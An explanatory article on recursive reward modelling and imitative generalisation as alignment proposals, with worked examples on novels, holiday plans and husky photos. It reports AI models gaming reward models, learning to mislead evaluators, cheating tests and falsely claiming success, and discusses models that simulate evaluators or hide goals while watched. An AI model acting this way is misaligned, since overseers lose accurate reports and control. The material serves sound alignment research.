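# Imitative Generalisation and Recursive Reward Modelling: Learning Human Values Beyond What People Can Judge Directly

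## Why is ordinary human feedback not enough?

Imitative generalisation and recursive reward modelling are two proposals for training AI on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. In recursive reward modelling, the person judging a model's work gets help from other AI models, which people trained earlier on simpler tasks. Imitative generalisation searches for readable background knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict known data. It then trains a model to imitate the predictions people make with that knowledge. Both are closer to research programmes than to finished algorithms, and both respond to the limits of learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models.

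### Learning from comparisons

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to do whatever scores well, but nobody has a formula for scoring a summary's quality. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues got the score from people. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. One neural network learned to predict the contractors' choices, and a second learned to behave in ways that the first would score highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which had no obvious scoring formula.

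The evaluator is the person whose judgements supply the training signal, and the reward model is the network that learns to predict those judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers use this method for language models. They first train a model to follow instructions. Then they collect evaluators' choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

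The reward model gives each answer a single number. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, that the evaluator picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice, which here is 0.31 if the evaluator picks A and 1.31 if the evaluator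 picks B.

The same calculation also works in reverse, from preferences to scores. If 73 out of 100 evaluators prefer A, the best-fitting scores put A about one point ahead. The gap is the same whether A is the better answer or only looks better, because the formula does not include correctness.

A reward model can also fail to match its evaluator's judgments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model for an Atari game and trained a new player against it. The reward model's score rose while the real game score collapsed. New comparisons can fix this kind of loophole, since anyone watching can see that the game is going badly. But two gaps would remain even if the reward model matched its evaluator's judgments perfectly.

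### Work that takes too long, or too much skill, to judge

Reward modelling assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. This is often true, but Leike and colleagues list domains where people cannot judge outcomes directly. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network is too complex, and the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem appear too late. Their worked example is a fantasy novel. An evaluator would have to read the whole book to give a single score, and training needs a great many scores.

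In cases like these, somebody could reach a sound judgement given a month, a specialist or a good set of notes. An evaluator who has none of these judges more hastily, and training then makes the model good at satisfying that hasty judgement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often human evaluators misjudged a model's answers before and after training on feedback. On question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The answers had become more convincing without becoming more correct. Correctness did improve when the researchers rewarded it directly, so the problem seems to be the reward signal and not the training procedure.

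*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found something similar. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, a much higher share than before. The training also made empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) more common on a benchmark of marketplace conversations.

These figures reflect a selection effect. Evaluators penalise the errors they notice, so training removes those errors and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this effect to be strongest on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies. They also collect examples of milder problems in models from spring 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete,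 Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates could be measured because people caught the failures.

Developers now avoid part of the problem by training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers or code with tests. Lambert treats this as a separate stage of training alongside human feedback. This method does not help with tasks that a program can't check, such as judging a novel or deciding whether a research paper's conclusions follow from its data.

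### Knowledge that no one can check

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world with machine learning but without Newton. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts later positions very accurately. Anyone can check those predictions against the sky. But whatever the network has learned about why the planets move as they do is hidden in millions of numerical weights, and the astronomers have no theory of their own to compare it with.

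In 2020, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, called such knowledge "inaccessible information". He informally defined information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that outputs checkable facts happens to output it as well, and as inaccessible otherwise. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting and listening, but what she is thinking may be inaccessible, even when a network predicts her speech well precisely because it represents her thoughts. Similarly, people can check what a bank statement shows, but how much money its owner really has may be inaccessible.

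Giving the evaluator more time is of limited use here, because the model may base its answer on millions of small regularities that add up to something like an intuition with a good track record. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes ways to widen the set of questions developers can train on. They can include questions where people recognise a good answer when they see it, questions where AI help lets people recognise a good explanation of a good answer, and questions that an experiment will settle. Barnes still thinks it unlikely that these together cover everything a model learns from raw data.

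Developers train on questions they can check and hope the model will also answer the rest honestly. But at least two policies fit the checkable questions: giving the true answer, or at least the one the model has worked out, and giving the answer people would believe. Researchers who later worked on eliciting latent knowledge call a model that follows the second policy a human simulator.

In a hypothetical example, evaluators label 1,000 questions and get 990 right. A truthful model matches 990 of the labels, while a human simulator matches all 1,000, so training slightly favours the simulator. If developers find and remove the ten wrong labels, both models score 990 out of 990, and the data no longer distinguish them. The models will still give different answers to some later question where people hold a false belief and cannot discover the error.

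Christiano argues that a network may settle on simulating people because this is simpler than reporting honestly. Suppose a network already predicts checkable facts well, including facts about how people behave. It would need new machinery to translate its internal representation of Alice into an honest report on her state of mind, but it can simulate the evaluator just by replacing the question "is Alice happy?" with "which answer to that question would the evaluator accept?" The second question asks for a prediction about observable behaviour, which the network already does well. Answering it also earns a better score where the truth looks slightly wrong to evaluators.

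Christiano also raised several points against this argument. Working out what is true and then what to say takes more computation than just reporting what is true, so a training method that favoured using less computation might favour honesty. However, he did not see how to exploit this without making the model less capable. A weak model may also understand its evaluators too poorly to simulate them. He described the argument as informal and thought its gaps might still leave room for a solution.

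### Distribution shift and the wrong prior

A machine learning model is trained on labelled data, D, and then used to answer new cases, D′. If both are random samples from the same pool, the task is same-distribution (IID, "independent and identically distributed") prediction. Neural networks are good at this, and their error on labelled cases held back from training is a fair estimate of their average error on new ones. If D′ differs systematically from D, there is a distribution shift, and the estimate no longer applies.

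Even without a shift, the assurance covers only average performance. A model that gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 questions has about a 90% chance of answering 1,000 training questions without giving one, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one over the next 10,000.

When a model is trained to be honest, the shift from D to D′ is unavoidable, because D contains the questions people can check and D′ contains the ones they cannot. Nobody can label a sample from D′ to measure how well the model does there. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about training on easier substitutes for a hard task. If developers cannot evaluate the hard task, they cannot measure whether the training carried over to it.

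What happens after a shift depends on which rule the network picked up from among those that fit D. Barnes illustrates this with dog breeds. Every husky in D stands on snow, while D′ has some on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels in its lower half" fit D equally well. The odds between two such hypotheses after seeing the data are

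odds after = odds before × (chance of the data under one hypothesis / chance of the data under the other)

The last term is 1 when both hypotheses fit the data equally well, and it stays at 1 however many examples of huskies on snow we add. The prior, or starting odds, therefore determines which hypothesis is favoured. A person's prior strongly favours the wolf-like dog. A network's prior is a by-product of its architecture and training method, and no one chose it for being sensible.

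Christiano considered this a safety problem as well as a cause of wasted data. In theory, the problem is limited, because for every computable rival Q, a "universal" prior P has some constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c·Q(x) on all data x. Its total extra loss relative to Q therefore never exceeds log(1/c). But when c is tiny, this bound still allows many serious mistakes before there is enough data to correct them.

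Christiano also saw a risk that a network with a poor prior may come to contain a reasoning process with a better one. This inner process may pursue a goal of its own that coincides with good prediction only while people are checking. Similarly, in a search over programs written in a language that requires every character to be repeated ten times, the best explanation of the data may begin with a short translator from a better language and continue in that language. Christiano thought it was unclear how serious this problem would be in practice. He preferred to give the outer system a good prior from the start, so that no inner process could outperform it.

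Experiments partly support the worry about shift, though none of them tests superhuman knowledge. The closest test of whether models follow truth or human belief is in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed language models labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about claims where appearance and fact diverge, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, which is true but sounds false. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between tracking what is true and what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks held steady. The researchers put the examples in a prompt rather than training on them, and "sounds true" is only a stand-in for "an evaluator would believe it". Still, the same model can evidently generalise either way, and ordinary benchmark scores do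 not show which way it is generalising.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) examined ability instead of honesty. It sorted questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained a mid-sized model on one level at a time and tested it on all ten. Training only on the easier levels did not generalise to the harder ones. Earlier work had been more encouraging, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspect that its datasets were too easy. They built three harder kinds, in which some feature was more prominent than truth, the training set was imbalanced, or some questions had no answer the model could give. No technique they tried did reliably well on any of the three.

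### Which proposal answers which gap

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in November 2018, addresses work that people could judge with enough help. The help comes from models that people have already trained on easier tasks. Amplification and debate, also proposed in 2018, have a similar aim. Amplification lets a person answer a hard question by splitting it among AI helpers, then trains a model to imitate the result. In debate, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) summarises it, competing models argue for and against a claim, and a human judge assesses the arguments instead of the underlying task.

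Imitative generalisation addresses knowledge that a model has learned from data but no one can check. Christiano proposed it in 2020 as "learning the prior", and Barnes, who had worked on it with him at OpenAI, renamed it the following year. It relies on human judgement for the step from D to D′ and uses neural networks only for predictions within the same distribution. The division of labour is not strict, because background knowledge as long as a library would be too much for a person to read, and Barnes expects people to need amplification or debate to use it.

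## How does recursive reward modelling work?

Recursive reward modelling repeats ordinary reward modelling on a series of harder and harder tasks. The method stays the same at each step except for how much help the evaluator has when judging.

### The procedure

Leike and colleagues call the models A1, A2, A3 and so on. A1 learns a task that people can judge without help. Every later model, A(k), goes through a loop:

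1. A(k) attempts its task and produces some results.
2. The previous model, A(k−1), acts as the assistant and gives the evaluator information about those results.
3. The evaluator reads this information, looks at as much of the results as is practical, and gives feedback, for example by choosing the better of two.
4. A reward model learns from this feedback and its scores train A(k), as in ordinary reward modelling. Then the loop starts again.

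Once A(k) is good enough, it becomes the assistant for A(k+1).

The assistant might summarise a large body of data, look up background facts, solve a sub-problem that the evaluator gives it, or interpret what is happening inside A(k)'s network. It does a different job from the model in training. For instance, A1 might summarise the chapters that A2 writes.

If x is a result, the reward model in step 4 aims for

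reward(x) ≈ the evaluator's judgement of x after reading A(k−1)'s report on x

The trained reward model stands in for the evaluator and the assistant, so neither has to examine every attempt. This matters because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Learning a single Atari game, for example, can take the equivalent of weeks of play.

The evaluator judges only results, so the model has to work out which of its actions led to them. Someone judging a game of Go has to know who won, but not which of 200 moves decided the game. A(k) can therefore find methods that no person would have thought of, which is hard to achieve by training a model to copy people.

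Leike and colleagues describe training the models one after another because this is easier to follow. They think training them all together might work better in practice, because each assistant would then train on the kind of results it will have to report on. The models could even be copies of a single network in different roles.

The case for trusting the last model in the series resembles a proof by induction. It assumes that A1 does what people intend, since they can judge it directly. It also assumes that if one model does what people intend, the next model trained with its help will too. Every model in the series would then do what people intend. This only works if small mistakes do not grow from one step to the next, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether they would.

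### Two assumptions

The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn its user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues point out that most people can learn what others want, and that machine learning models can already learn concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They acknowledge that learned models can fail on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, but do not think this contradicts the assumption.

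They also give a short argument that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. Let H be the set of all histories (complete records of what a model observed and did) in which the model behaved acceptably. Suppose the reward is positive every few steps if the history belongs to H, and zero otherwise. A model that maximises this reward will stay within H. Nobody can write H down, so the practical question is whether a network can learn a close enough copy of this reward from a feasible amount of feedback, and whether the trained model then behaves in the way that is rewarded.

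The second assumption is that, for many tasks people care about, judging a result is easier than producing it. "Easier" can mean needing less labour or fewer insights, or it can have a more formal meaning from the theory of computation. If this assumption were false, an assistant capable enough to help judge A(k)'s work might be as hard to train as A(k) itself. Recursion also requires each assistant's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge.

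Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing it, but yes-or-no questions are an exception. If an engineer asks a model whether a bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry and it answers only "yes", the engineer has to do the whole calculation to judge the answer. Leike and colleagues propose asking for an explanation as well. If the model sets out the loads and stresses, the engineer can check them line by line, which is usually quicker than working them out from scratch. Researchers dispute how far the assumption holds on the hardest tasks.

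Both assumptions concern one model and one user. Leike and colleagues set aside the questions of whose preferences a model should follow and how to weigh one person's against another's.

### Judging a novel

An evaluator comparing two 100,000-word drafts of a fantasy novel needs more than 13 hours to read them at 250 words a minute. A thousand such comparisons would take about 13,300 hours.

In Leike and colleagues' version, assistants summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each job covers one aspect of the book and produces far less text than a novel. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, although few could write a good novel.

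Suppose the reports on draft A show that a character who dies in chapter 9 makes a speech in chapter 14, that there are few spelling mistakes, that the villain is convincing and that two chapters are slow. Draft B has more spelling mistakes, but its plot is consistent. The evaluator opens chapters 9 and 14 of draft A to confirm the error, decides that a plot error matters more than spelling, and chooses B. Leike and colleagues expect the evaluator to combine the reports into one overall judgement, but give no formula for it. The reward model learns from the choice, and the novel-writing model then learns from the reward model.

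If the reports on each draft come to 2,000 words, reading both sets takes 16 minutes, so a thousand comparisons take about 270 hours, plus any spot checks. But people also have to train the assistants, using the same method. To train the plot summariser, an evaluator might read a 4,000-word chapter and choose the better of two summaries. The chapter takes 16 minutes to read, so a thousand comparisons add about another 270 hours. Even if all four assistants took that long to train, the total would be about a tenth of the time needed to read the drafts in full.

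This estimate is too optimistic in one respect, because some of the jobs can't be learned from single chapters. For example, how a character develops only becomes clear over the whole book. An evaluator training the assistant for that job would need help too, perhaps from the chapter summariser, which adds another layer.

The reports also have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks some aspect of the result, A(k) can do anything with that aspect. None of the four assistants checks for plagiarism, for example, so a novel copied from an existing book could get excellent reports. Leike and colleagues suggest training one model to propose how to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what the proposal leaves out.

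Their second example is a model that runs experiments and writes a research paper. The evaluator's assistant works like a peer reviewer, checking whether the experiments were done properly, the paper reports them accurately and the findings are new. They also compare the scheme to a company in which each manager judges only the people directly below, with help from other teams. In this company, the evaluator trains the staff to do their jobs and the managers to assess them.

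### Splitting up the evaluation instead of the task

Recursive reward modelling differs from having assistants do parts of the main task, a method the paper calls imitating expert reasoning. Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, made this distinction in the forum thread under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the LessWrong post that announced the paper. He was replying to a commenter who thought recursive reward modelling split up the task, and who imagined a model that works out 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by handing 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 to other models and adding their answers.

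The paper illustrates that other method with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might divide this into three smaller questions, about Denmark's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long shops store them. A model then learns to copy how the expert divides the question and combines the answers. In recursive reward modelling, the main model can reach its estimate by any method. Assistants then help evaluate the estimate, for instance by checking the population figure or looking for a source of pineapples that it missed. Evaluators may also comment on how the model reasoned, but they don't have to.

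Leike and colleagues expect a model that copies expert reasoning to be easier to understand and trust, but they think it may not be competitive because its performance depends on how good the expert's reasoning is.

In Leike's example from the thread, one model proposes a plan, x, and a second model, which does not contribute to the plan, names its largest weakness, y. The evaluator decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, then uses that assessment to judge x. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, found the scheme "less recursive" than amplification or debate, because helping to judge a novel is a different kind of task from writing one, whereas an argument breaks down into smaller arguments.

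The assistants form a tree when there are several aspects to judge and several layers of help. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike described how to build one, using the example of a model that designs computer chips. Even an expert could not follow the complete design, but people can list what they want from a chip, such as speed and low heat. Each item becomes a task for an assistant, which might write a report on the chip's thermal properties. If people can't judge that report either, they list what a good thermal report needs and add assistants for those items. They continue until they can judge every task at the bottom of the tree unaided. Training then starts with the assistants at the bottom and moves up.

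Leike expected human experts to decide how to divide the evaluation. He thought training models to propose the divisions was a matter for the distant future. He also thought three to five layers might be enough for many tasks. If every model needs three assistants, three layers contain 39 assistants and five layers contain 363.

In late 2019 the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage". Leike explained that a good test task has to be too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for existing models to learn, and few tasks are both. One workaround was to pretend that chess has no built-in way to tell who has won. A player who barely knows the rules may struggle to recognise checkmate, but an assistant could help by colouring the squares under attack. Leike thought this would teach researchers something about training on slightly faulty judgements, although simpler experiments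 could do that too.

### The comparison with logic

Leike and colleagues use formal logic to describe what each extra layer adds. They took the idea from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who had introduced it in *AI safety via debate*. To keep things simple, suppose the evaluator either passes or fails each proposal. Let φ(x) mean "the evaluator passes proposal x". In ordinary reward modelling, the model looks for a proposal that passes, which is possible if

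there is an x such that φ(x), or in symbols ∃x. φ(x)

Now add an assistant that criticises the proposal. Let φ(x, y) mean "x passes even after the evaluator has considered criticism y". The assistant succeeds when the proposal fails, so it looks for the most damaging y. A proposal that survives the most damaging criticism would survive all the others as well. The main model can therefore succeed only if

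there is an x such that for every y, φ(x, y), or in symbols ∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

The assistant raises only one criticism, but if it is the worst one, the evaluator reaches the same result as if they had considered every possible criticism.

A version of Irving and colleagues' holiday example is small enough to check by hand. Someone wants a warm trip that starts in three weeks and fits a budget. The main model can propose Alaska, Bali or Hawaii, and the assistant can raise one of three objections.

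| Proposal (x) | "Your passport won't arrive in time" | "It costs too much" | "It will be cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | passes | passes | fails |
| Bali | fails | passes | passes |
| Hawaii | passes | passes | passes |

An evaluator without an assistant might approve Bali because it is warm and affordable, and forget about the passport. An assistant can prevent this by raising the passport problem. It can also rule out Alaska by mentioning the cold, but no objection rules out Hawaii, so the formula is true with Hawaii as x.

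If Hawaii is no longer available, both remaining trips have a fatal objection and the formula is false. But suppose a third model can reply to the objection, and finds that an express passport service takes only two weeks. Bali now passes. With z for the reply, the formula becomes

there is an x such that for every y there is a z such that φ(x, y, z), or in symbols ∃x ∀y ∃z. φ(x, y, z)

Here A3 proposes the trip, A2 objects and A1 helps the evaluator judge the objection. Each further layer alternately adds another "there is" or "for every". The evaluator's workload hardly grows. With 1,000 possible trips and 1,000 possible objections to each, there would be a million pairs, but the evaluator sees only one objection for each trip the main model proposes.

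Leike and colleagues draw two conclusions from the comparison. When the evaluator's check is quick, the one-layer formula corresponds to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once. Anyone can check a proposed route by ticking off the towns, but no known method finds one quickly on every map. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. Leike and colleagues count this belief as support for their second assumption.

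They also conclude that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks, since almost every formal statement that mathematicians care about can be written with a finite number of alternating "there is" and "for every" steps. This conclusion assumes that every model makes the best possible move and that the evaluator applies φ correctly. Paul Christiano noted in the forum thread that the analogy is loose because training does not really find the best move at each step. In the holiday example, if the assistant overlooks the passport, the evaluator accepts Bali, because the proposal has been tested only against the objections the assistant thought of.

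Leike added that real judgements don't have to be pass or fail, and that the help can be something other than text. An assistant could also summarise without trying to defeat the proposal, as the ones for the novel do, but the formula fits critics much better than summarisers.

### Where the proposal came from

Wei Dai, who often writes about AI alignment, posted the first comment in the LessWrong thread. He asked whether the proposal was just part of Christiano's existing programme, because Christiano had already written about applying reward modelling recursively. Dai was glad that Christiano's ideas would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind might not have an independent approach.

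Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure". When he and his colleagues developed the idea, they thought amplification meant imitating expert reasoning. They learned otherwise partly by consulting Christiano, and their paper describes recursive reward modelling as one form of amplification. Christiano agreed that it fitted his framework, and said he understood that the DeepMind group had reached it mostly independently. He hoped that work on each would inform the other. Dai then asked whether the group had read Christiano's earlier post, but nobody in the thread answered. The general idea of recursion was therefore not new in November 2018, but the paper added a specific version for models that act in the world, with worked examples and a list of problems to study.

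Dai also objected that human evaluators are reliable only in familiar situations, and that a capable AI might change the world until its user's judgements no longer made sense. Leike called this "an obviously important problem" but said it was outside the paper's scope. He said that evaluators would at least have to notice when their judgement was unreliable and ask for more help. Dai replied that the problem could not be set aside so easily. He imagined a user whose preferences are sensible in a narrow range of situations and partly random everywhere else. If an AI faithfully follows those preferences even where they are partly random, it seems wrong to call it aligned with the user.

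Leike left DeepMind after four years and joined OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). By August 2022, recursive reward modelling was the basis of OpenAI's main work on helping people evaluate AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes assistants that summarise a book's chapters, find quotes and links for checking facts, and critique a model's answers.

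Leike argued more fully for the method later that year in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. If judging is easier than producing, an assistant about as capable as the model in training has the easier job, so the person it helps should have the advantage. Leike did not expect this to work indefinitely, but he thought it only had to work long enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. Those systems could then help solve the harder problems.

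He also wanted to avoid relying on models to behave well on kinds of task that nobody had checked. He proposed choosing the tasks for human evaluation at random from everything the model does, so that the reward model would only have to make predictions about tasks from the same distribution as its training examples. People could check any judgement by evaluating each assistant's work separately, then using that work to help evaluate the layer above. This avoids having to generalise from questions people can check to questions they can't, but only for tasks where the assistants' help makes people able to evaluate the results.

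Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment overall when he wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. But he reported little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, although his team had spent much of 2025 working on methods for supervising them. His best guess at the reason was that reasoning doesn't help on the tasks for which the team had labels, so its methods had little to add.

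## How does imitative generalisation work?

Imitative generalisation deals with knowledge in a dataset too large for anyone to read. Christiano published the method in *Learning the prior* (July 2020), building it up from an ordinary forecasting problem.

### From reading everything to reading a few pages

Suppose D holds forecasting questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and D′ holds questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, a person can forecast each question in D′ without machine learning, by reading all of D and learning what they can from it.

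If D′ grows to a million questions while D stays readable, the person who has read D forecasts 5,000 questions picked at random from D′. A network trained to predict those forecasts then fills in the other 995,000. The person still generalises from the past to the future, while the network only generalises from a random sample of D′ to the rest of D′.

The hard case is when D is also too long for a person to read. At ten seconds each, a billion examples would take one reader more than 300 years without a break. Christiano supposed that people have time to read only a few pages, so he proposed giving them a short text, the background hypothesis z, in place of the data. It might contain some explicit forecasting models, a few important assumptions, and guesses for a wide range of numerical quantities.

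People can judge how plausible this text looks on its face, which gives the human prior. They can also take the text on faith and use it to answer a question, which gives the human likelihood. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time. A computer then looks for the text with the highest score:

score(z) = log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D

Here x is a question, y is its known answer, and P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would give to y if they assumed z was true. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the score, and smaller probabilities lower it more. A good z is therefore believable and leads people to the right answers on D. The highest-scoring text is z\*. People use it to answer a random sample of D′, and a network learns to imitate their answers.

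In a comment on Barnes's post about the method, Sanghyeon Seo gave a small example. In past wars, 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15. Three rules fit both results equally well: the larger army wins, an even-numbered army beats an odd-numbered one, or an army wins if it is exactly ten times the size of the other. The next war is 50 against 10. Only the first rule predicts a winner, since both armies are even and one is five times the other. People find the other two rules absurd, so the method picks the first and predicts that the larger army will win.

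Christiano's name for the method, "learning the prior", came from his aim of replacing a network's accidental starting assumptions with human ones. Barnes's name, "imitative generalisation", dates from January 2021 and describes how the final network imitates the way people generalise. "We've been through a lot of names and none of them are good," she said in an April interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

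### The match with Bayes' rule

The score is Bayes' rule written in logarithms. The rule gives the probability of z after seeing D as

P(z | D) = P(z) × P(D | z) / P(D)

P(D) is the same for every z, so it does not affect which z scores highest. If the answers in D are independent once z is fixed, then P(D | z) is the product of P(y | x, z) over all the pairs. Multiplying this product by P(z) and taking the logarithm gives Christiano's score. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that the z with the highest score is the text that a person would have thought most probable after updating on the whole of D.

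The independence assumption lets people look at one example at a time. It also means that z has to contain anything people could learn about one example from another. If D shows that a forecaster is always too optimistic, someone looking at that forecaster's fiftieth forecast will know this only if z includes it.

In a comment on Barnes's post, David Krueger asked why not just ask people for their final beliefs. Barnes replied that people can't form those beliefs because they can't update on all of D. They can supply the prior and the likelihood, and the computer combines these across D.

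A full Bayesian update would keep every hypothesis and give each one a weight, instead of choosing a winner. Christiano wanted z to be able to express this kind of uncertainty. In an epidemic, for example, z might say that the number of people each case infects is equally likely to be anything between 2 and 3. In that version z describes a distribution over hypotheses h, and the score becomes

score(z) = average of log P(D | h) over hypotheses h drawn from z − KL(z ‖ prior)

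KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far z has moved from the prior. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The score also equals log P(D) − KL(z ‖ posterior), so it is highest when z equals the Bayesian posterior. The appendix to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* has a plus sign in front of the divergence from the prior, which must be a mistake, since it would reward z for moving away from what people find plausible.

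Barnes also told AXRP that she didn't mean the method to produce a single best guess. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the method, as concretely described, still seems to produce one. The examples below use a single best guess because the arithmetic is simpler.

### The husky example in numbers

The method is only worth using if people's starting assumptions differ from a network's, and for images they still do. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that vision models organise images differently from people, and that the models become more robust when they organise images more like people do.

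In Barnes's example, the labellers know what dogs are but not what the breeds are called, and z is a guidebook for labelling photos. Suppose D holds 100 photos of huskies, all on snow, and no other breed in D stands on snow. We compare two guidebooks that differ only in their entry for huskies. With either one, labellers give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each husky photo, so each guidebook's fit is 100 × log 0.95, or about −5.13. (The logarithms are natural ones and the figures are made up.)

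| Entry for "husky" | Human prior | Log prior | Fit to 100 huskies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy, wolf-like dog | 10⁻³ | −6.91 | −5.13 | −12.04 |
| Any picture with white ground | 10⁻⁸ | −18.42 | −5.13 | −23.55 |

The wolf-like entry scores about 11.5 higher, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two priors (100,000). Labellers then use this guidebook on D′ and correctly label a husky standing on grass.

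The result changes if the snow rule fits slightly better. This could easily happen, because a dog half hidden by a snowdrift is hard to recognise from a short description, but anyone can see that the ground is white. Suppose labellers using the snow rule give the correct label a probability of 0.99. Each photo now favours the snow rule by log(0.99/0.95), or about 0.041, so the snow rule wins after about 280 photos (11.5/0.041). With 1,000 photos it leads by 29.7, which is odds of about 8 trillion to one.

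The human prior favours sensible hypotheses by a fixed amount. This is enough to decide between hypotheses that fit D about equally well. But if an absurd rule keeps fitting slightly better as D grows, its advantage can outweigh the prior, and the method is meant for cases where D is enormous. The likelihood also depends on how well people can *apply* a rule, so a false rule that is easy to apply can score higher than a true one that is hard.

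A guidebook with a more detailed husky entry would help. Suppose this entry describes the husky's ears, tail and face markings. Its prior is 10⁻⁵ because it makes more claims, but it raises the labellers' probability to 0.98. At 280 photos it scores about 4 higher than either of the other entries. The snow rule would overtake it only after about 680 photos, and never if the longer entry also reached 0.99.

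A few counterexamples would help even more. If labellers using the snow rule give only a 0.01 chance that a dog on grass is a husky, each labelled photo of a husky on grass lowers that rule's score by about 4.6 relative to the short wolf-like entry. Seven of these photos would cancel the snow rule's lead from 1,000 photos on snow, but there is no guarantee that D contains any.

Keeping a full distribution instead of only the most probable candidate makes a difference only when the top candidates have similar probabilities. At 280 photos, if these two short entries are the only candidates, the posterior is 49% for the wolf-like dog and 51% for the snow rule. Someone using both would give a husky on grass about a 47% chance of being a husky, while someone using only the snow rule would give it 1%. By 1,000 photos, almost all the posterior probability is on the snow rule, so the two approaches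 give nearly the same predictions.

On AXRP, Barnes described a more serious rival: a hypothesis that consists only of an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. It gets all the answers in D right, but nobody knows whether the network's answers on D′ will be any good, so the original problem remains. Only the human prior can keep this hypothesis from winning. If copying the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 and a readable guidebook gives it 0.95, then over 10,000 photos the network's log-likelihood is higher by about 503 nats. For the guidebook to win, people would have to find the instruction to copy about 10²¹⁸ times less plausible.

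No one has a reason to hold such an extreme view, since trained networks often label photos correctly. Barnes wanted a hypothesis that shows people the structure inside the network to beat one that requires them to trust a black box. She thought this was "sort of doable" but found it very confusing.

### The four training steps

So far we have assumed that somebody can supply every prior and likelihood the score needs. A search that tries 10,000 guidebooks on 100,000 photos would need a billion human judgements. Barnes therefore trains networks to predict what people would say:

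1. **Collect judgements and imitate them.** People look at candidate texts and answer "how plausible is z?" They also look at questions from D, each with its answer, and say "how plausible is y as an answer to x, assuming z?" One network learns to predict the judgements about texts, and another learns to predict the judgements about answers.
2. **Search for z\*.** The computer uses these predictions to score texts and looks for the one with the highest total.
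3. **Keep the judgements up to date.** While the search is running, people judge the kinds of text it has reached, and both networks train on the new judgements.
4. **Answer new cases.** People look at cases from D′ and say how plausible each possible answer is, assuming z\*. A third network learns to predict what they say, and this is the network that people finally use.

In step 4 of the dog example, a labeller sees the finished guidebook and a photo of a husky on grass, and says how likely it is that the dog is a husky.

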